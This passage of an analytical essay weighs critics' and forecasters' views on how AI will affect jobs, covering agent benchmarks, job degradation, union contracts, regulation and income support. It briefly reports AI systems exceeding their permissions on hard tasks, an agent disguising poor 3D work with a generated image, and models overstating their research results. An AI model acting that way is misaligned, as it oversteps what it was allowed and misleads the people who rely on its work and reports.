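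That was in July. In September OpenAI released a new model, and its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. The company's previous model did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The test covers only one kind of failure, but it suggests that reliability can also improve quickly when developers work on it.

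Marcus also appeals to failed predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. A decade later, few if any radiologists have lost their jobs to AI. Narayanan also cites radiology, but he notes that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically and grown in number, and he says in his World Bank slides that nobody has identified a skill at which they outperform it. If so, Hinton's mistake was mainly about jobs, and radiology is poor evidence that the technology doesn't work. Past failed predictions are also weak evidence that the next one will fail, especially when recent forecasts have mostly underestimated what AI can do.

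Marcus cites a gap that Anthropic found between actual and possible use of AI in fields such as finance and architecture. Narayanan, discussing the same kind of gap, says that people may simply be slow to adopt AI, or that those who try it may have discovered limits that the industry doesn't know about. Only the second explanation supports Marcus's technical argument. If adoption is just slow, the gap could close without any improvement in the models.

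### The Remote Labor Index

Marcus's most concrete evidence was that AI agents could adequately complete fewer than 4.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test that Mazeika et al. (2025) had introduced the previous October to measure how much remote work AI can automate.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page describes a test of AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete on Upwork. The projects range from architectural drawings and animation to data analysis and web applications. Half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. They vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good, which is the standard for counting a project as automated.

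Marcus was right when he wrote, since the best published score was then 4.17%. By July it was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The leading agent's score rose from about one project in 40 when the test launched to about one in six, in well under a year. The July leader ran on Anthropic's Fable 5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the figure for December is probably higher.

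Part of the rise came from better test conditions. In July, the agents had a critic to review their drafts, up to 24 hours per project, and more than 30 professional programs. The budget for Fable 5 was $150 per project, compared with $30 at launch. The result is just as relevant, since an employer would also give an agent good tools. But the work was still mostly poor. GPT-5.5 disguised an untextured, misshapen 3D model of a bathroom with a picture from an image generator, and clients would have rejected all three of the Fable 5 projects that the developers chose to illustrate.

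It's hard to convert 15.8% of projects into a percentage of jobs. The index is weighted toward design and other visual work, so it may understate what AI can do in accounting. It also leaves out any work that involves talking to clients, which makes it too easy as a test of whole occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, add that its tasks are well defined and self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't show that AI can do all the work of a profession. Marcus called the projects "jobs", which blurs the distinction he draws elsewhere in the same article.

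Epoch AI, a research group, ran a test closer to a real job by giving models its own work. In October it set six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summed up the result as "not yet". Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with the newest models, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One small research organisation doesn't represent the whole economy, but these results are better evidence for Marcus's conclusion than the score he cited.

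Some of his other claims have held up poorly. He wrote in April that models "still have trouble going beyond language", but GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC-AGI-3 result also counts against his older argument that these systems fail on cases unlike their training data. He can still argue that AI is too uneven to replace a whole worker, but that claim is weaker than it was in the spring.

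### A worker who needs no new factory

The factory comparison depends on firms having to rebuild themselves around AI, and they may not have to. Unlike an electric motor, an agent that uses a keyboard and screen can work with the software a firm already has, take instructions by email and report to a manager, much as a remote employee does. Companies already know how to add remote employees, so if agents become good enough to fill that role, much of the fourth stage might be unnecessary.

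Software engineering is an early example of how capable AI changes work. Agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) takes its figure from the company's share filing, where Anthropic also says that its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. That is no longer true, at least at the leading laboratories, but Anthropic still employs engineers, and their work is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor said people would do.

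Unlike an AI agent, a remote employee can also learn an office's unwritten habits over months, and she can lose her job or licence if she gets something badly wrong. Narayanan thinks that an agent can for now have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes work. That leaves a lot of low-stakes office work exposed to automation, so the argument for slow change is much stronger for surgeons than for people who update customer records.

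### If AI improves itself

People have had to make the improvements to every past technology. If AI took over AI research, systems far beyond today's might arrive before firms have adapted to the current ones. Such systems might also design the products, write the training manuals and plan the reorganisation, which would speed up the later stages as well as the first. The 40 years it took factories to adapt to electricity would then be a poor guide to how quickly firms will adapt to AI.

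Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the worst delays come from outside the AI system. A system that redesigns itself overnight still can't shorten a clinical trial, which may need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, or change a law that forbids its use. Narayanan adds that "self-improvement" can mean anything from a model testing thousands of small changes to its own design and keeping those that work, which researchers have automated for years, to a model replacing the creativity of the worldwide research community. He expects the first kind to make AI faster and cheaper without making it humanlike.

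The clinical trial example favours the skeptics' case, because few other kinds of work face a ten-year regulatory delay. In ordinary office work, the obstacles outside the technology are mostly habit, liability and the trouble of reorganising, and a much more capable system might overcome these faster than electricity did. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to their *AI as Normal Technology* guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

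They have also changed their minds about how near it is. In that guide, from September 2025, they said that the field was nowhere close. By July 2026 Narayanan was telling an audience of AI researchers that it was achievable in the lab. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new organisation whose work will include measuring progress towards it. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended tasks and tasks where a computer can check the answer, at which AI is advancing rapidly. Mathematics fits this account, because a computer can check a proof. In July Narayanan acknowledged that AI had produced a few creative results in narrow areas of mathematics. By September OpenAI had said that its model had helped to solve long-standing open problems, which makes "a few" look out of date.

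Two tests in 2026 looked directly at open-ended research. In one, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues, who worked within Kapoor and Narayanan's evaluation project, gave agents two questions that human researchers had already answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who knew the answers rejected both of the resulting papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and the organisers had a thesis to defend, but the judges' long experience with the problems makes their verdict hard to dismiss.

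Epoch AI, which is not defending a skeptical thesis, asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they hadn't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from invention rather than memory.

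## What would the critics have governments and workers do?

Bender and Hanna want workers to prepare more for their jobs getting worse than for losing them. In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book, they predict that AI won't take your job but "will make your job a lot worse". Job degradation means that work continues but becomes worse paid, less secure, more closely watched or less skilled. It can happen even if the technology is mediocre, because an employer only needs output good enough for a lower-paid worker to fix.

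### How jobs get worse

Their main example is Hollywood screenwriting. Studios pay less for rewriting a script than for writing an original one. If a chatbot produces a bad first draft, the studio can hire a writer to "rewrite" it at the lower rate, even when she has to replace nearly all of it. Bender and Hanna say that similar things have happened to graphic designers, video game artists and journalists, some of whom lost their careers and then returned for a fraction of their old pay to correct the software's output.

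The Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed nearly 800 people in January 2024. Of the translators who replied, 36% said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. People with a grievance were probably more likely to reply, and the survey didn't separate correction work from other work. But the results suggest how the number of translators could stay the same while their jobs got worse.

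In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender said that once people think of humans and language models alike as systems for putting out words, it is a small step to valuing workers only by how many words they produce, which makes for a dehumanizing workplace. Employers can also use software to monitor their staff. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) pooled 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. It found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, and a small increase in stress. Most of that monitoring predates chatbots, so the study is evidence about workplace surveillance in general.

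Some of the worst jobs are hidden behind products that look automatic. Bender and Hanna mention people in poorer countries who moderate content, test chatbots for toxic output or remotely drive vehicles that companies advertise as fully automated. In January 2023 Time magazine investigated Sama, a contractor whose Kenyan employees labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. Its reporter read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four workers. The labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs.

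In September 2026 Hanna discussed workers' experience of AI with the journalist Brian Merchant. Merchant (2026) said in his introduction to the conversation, in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, that AI hasn't replaced tens of millions of workers and is "mostly making them miserable". He cited a Glassdoor report that employees are growing more negative about AI and angrier at bosses who push it on them. Hanna co-founded the Luddite Lab, which offers resources to workers facing AI in their workplaces.

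This evidence shows that job degradation happens, but not that it is more common than job loss, because none of these studies counted both. The payroll records show fewer young people in exposed occupations, which suggests that AI also removes openings, and a survey about how work feels leaves out people who never got hired. Some of the anger that Glassdoor found may come from fear of replacement.

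### What the writers won

The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio can't use a chatbot's draft as a reason to pay a writer less or deny her credit. It has to tell her when material it gives her came from AI. It can't require her to use AI, but she may if the studio agrees. The two sides left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts.

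The contract dealt with the rewriting problem, but it can't make a studio order more scripts. Video game performers won related terms in July 2025. Companies need performers' consent to make digital replicas of them, and performers can suspend it during a strike.

Only about one in ten US workers belongs to a union, so Bender and Hanna also want regulation. Merchant reports that in September 2026 union leaders in California were pressing Governor Gavin Newsom to approve a set of bills against surveillance and exploitation at work. The legislature had just passed 26 bills on AI and social media in the last week of its session, many of them about children and addictive features. But in October 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill the legislature had passed to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people.

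Bender and Hanna also recommend ridiculing AI systems and refusing to use them. Refusal is easier for a professor than for someone whose manager requires the software, which is probably why they put contracts and regulation first.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would first have governments reduce uncertainty about AI. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat this as a policy goal in its own right and ask governments to fund research on risks and monitor how people actually use AI and where it fails. They want officials to judge every AI policy partly by whether it will produce better evidence.

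Their second aim is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb and adapt to harms it cannot predict. Many of the measures they recommend are "no regret" policies, which help however AI develops. These include fairer labour markets, a free press, more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems. They are more cautious about encouraging open models and competition, because those would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

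They propose stronger safety nets, training and compensation for people who lose from automation. They would also consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, which they think AI has already harmed. They list worsening labour conditions and large job losses in particular occupations among the risks of AI as a normal technology. They therefore share more of Bender and Hanna's concerns than their reputation as moderates might suggest.

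Kapoor and Narayanan offer an explanation for why governments haven't adopted these measures. It appears in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that is mostly about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They argue that resilience requires legislators to approve funding and many agencies to cooperate, which the US federal government does badly. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler, since a president can do it alone, and more satisfying, since the burden falls on the companies. This explanation is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in their programme, which depends on the sort of government they say the United States lacks.

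### The two-by-two chart

In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL) with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor and colleagues explain its position with a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects.

STABL puts people who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks at the top left of the diagram. This group includes many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics, who think slowing the technology is the main way to stay safe. People at the bottom right treat today's professions and organisations as fixed and insist that technology fit around them. STABL places itself at the top right, with people who expect AI to be transformative and also want to reform the institutions it has to pass through.

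Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes "a goal unto itself". Their examples are bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. In drug development, they would ask whether clinical trials could be made faster, whereas others might only observe that trials take years.

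This conflicts with much of worker-protection politics. A drivers' union that campaigns against robotaxis is defending an existing occupation, and if the cars are safer, its success will lead to more deaths. The Writers Guild contract is harder to classify, because it protects a profession by restricting what studios can do but also allows writers to use AI. It mostly settles who decides and who gets paid, so a reformer might well count it as a new institution.

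In defence of labour, Bender and Hanna's work suggests that professions protect the public as well as their members, because what matters in medicine, teaching or law is the thought behind the words and the relationship with the person. They also expect the powerful to keep human doctors and lawyers while everyone else gets a chatbot. That worry is serious where a government wants to cut an existing public service. It is less convincing for someone who can't afford a lawyer, since a ban on AI advice may leave her without any legal advice.

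The other answer is that workers who can block a technology can demand a share of its benefits, and they lose that leverage once it is in place. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to compensate those who lose out, but Tawil (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *The AI Labor Debate*, observes that policymakers failed to shield, retrain or compensate workers effectively when robots and trade took their jobs. A taxi driver who is told to accept robotaxis now and expect compensation later has good reason to want the compensation first. The disagreement may therefore be less about whether professions should change than about whether anyone will keep the promises made to workers.

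### Marcus's rules, and income support

Marcus wants binding regulation. He told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he still thinks so. Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to pause AI development and ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Marcus (2026) replied in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for several years, but that a permanent ban by one country went too far.

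Marcus also wants companies to pay for the damage they cause. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) criticizes people on the "technolibertarian right" who endorse liability and then use it as an argument against regulation. He thinks liability is pointless without rules suited to AI. On September 29, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, he said in an interview that self-regulation was "not enough" (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). A week later, he called the White House's safety frameworks insufficient too (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

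These proposals are mainly about safety. Marcus also advises employers to use AI to help the staff they have, but he takes job loss seriously in the long run. According to the Publishers Weekly review of his 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, he asks the federal government to consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because AI will probably make some jobs obsolete.

Some AI leaders also favour income support. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), an article for an organisation that promotes basic income, quotes Amodei as writing that large and permanent displacement would probably require "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force". Amodei suggests paying for it with taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Altman no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough by themselves, and prefers to give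 citizens a stake in the wealth that AI produces.

In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025), Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics scholar at the Hertie School in Berlin, suspects that some technologists like basic income because they think most people's efforts aren't worth anything. She adds that whoever pays the income can cut it off, whereas employment gives people security because others depend on them. Her view of the technologists' motives is only a guess, but her point about dependence applies whatever their motives are.

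### Does talk of the future crowd out the present?

Hanna told KQED that Senator Schumer was "focusing on the wrong things" when he asked his forum about the probability of doom, when people were already using AI to select targets in Gaza and to make fake pornography of real people. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, Marcus said he had the impression that executives talk about doomsday to distract people from immediate problems they don't know how to solve, such as discrimination and the use of copyrighted work.

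Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines describing AI as a catastrophic threat. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which most people still found more concerning.

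The experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading headlines. A Senate committee has limited time, so attention could be scarcer there. The headlines also weren't about automation, and a forecast of mass unemployment is closer to ordinary politics than a forecast of extinction. Sanders has used his office both to propose a pause on advanced AI and to campaign on jobs, which suggests one concern can lead to the other. But he is only one example, and he has a large staff.

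The claim is more convincing about money. International Labour Organization researchers estimated in 2018 that a basic income at the poverty line, with half as much for children, would cost 20 to 30% of GDP in middle- and high-income countries. A government that spent this much would have less for schools, clinics and labour inspectors. Mass retraining for occupations that might exist in 2035 would also compete with those services for money, but on a smaller scale.

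Other policies would help whether AI removes jobs or makes them worse, so Bender and Hanna could support most of them without accepting Amodei's forecast. Bargaining rights let workers negotiate over pay and surveillance now, and over layoffs if they come. US law already requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. If employers also had to report whether software was taking over the work, governments would learn how often that happens. Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone loses a job and has to take a lower-paid one. Tawil recommends pilots of wage insurance and applied training, along with better data, because these make sense under rival forecasts.

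### Preparing for something unlikely

Cheap preparation can be sensible even if the forecast is probably wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that AI will severely disrupt employment within ten years, costing $2 trillion in lost income and hardship.

A government could spend $5 billion on better data and a small wage-insurance scheme that it can expand quickly. If this reduced the damage by a tenth, it would save $200 billion in the bad case. At a 5% chance of disruption, the expected saving is $10 billion, twice the cost. A permanent programme that halved the damage would cost $400 billion and save $1 trillion in the bad case. Its expected saving is only $50 billion, so it isn't worth the cost unless the chance of disruption is at least 40%.

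The small scheme also makes it easier to wait. The government could start the large programme later if new data put the chance at 50%, but a sudden disruption might arrive before the programme was ready.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the 5% estimate. They reject this kind of calculation for AI risks because there is no set of similar past events from which to estimate the probability, and forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions are wrong. The small scheme comes close to meeting that standard. If it also does $3 billion of good by helping people who lose their jobs for other reasons, it would lose at most $2 billion even if the disruption never comes, while the large programme could waste $400 billion. People who disagree about the probability of disruption could therefore still prefer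 the small scheme.

Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) describes an example of preparation on this scale: pilot programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid participants roughly $1,300 a month for a year. The one-year limit keeps such a pilot cheap, and a city can stop it if it fails. But people who know that the money will end in twelve months may not behave as they would with an income for life, which limits what cities can learn from the pilot.

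The critics' best reply is that the calculation leaves out the harm that preparation can do. If hospitals had prepared for Hinton's forecast by training fewer radiologists, patients would now be waiting longer for scans. Bender and Hanna think the people selling AI want everyone else to believe it is inevitable and give up their say in the matter. A union that accepts that its members' jobs are doomed will probably bargain for severance pay rather than for control over how employers use the software. In the invented example, if publicity for the $5 billion scheme frightened enough students away from accounting to cause $10 billion of damage, the scheme would do more harm than good.

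How much it matters whether a forecast is right depends on how people prepare for it. A government can offer an accountant wage insurance without telling her that her profession is finished, and better data might show that it isn't. Closing accounting courses or replacing teachers with chatbots would be much harder to undo, and would help bring about the future that the forecast described.
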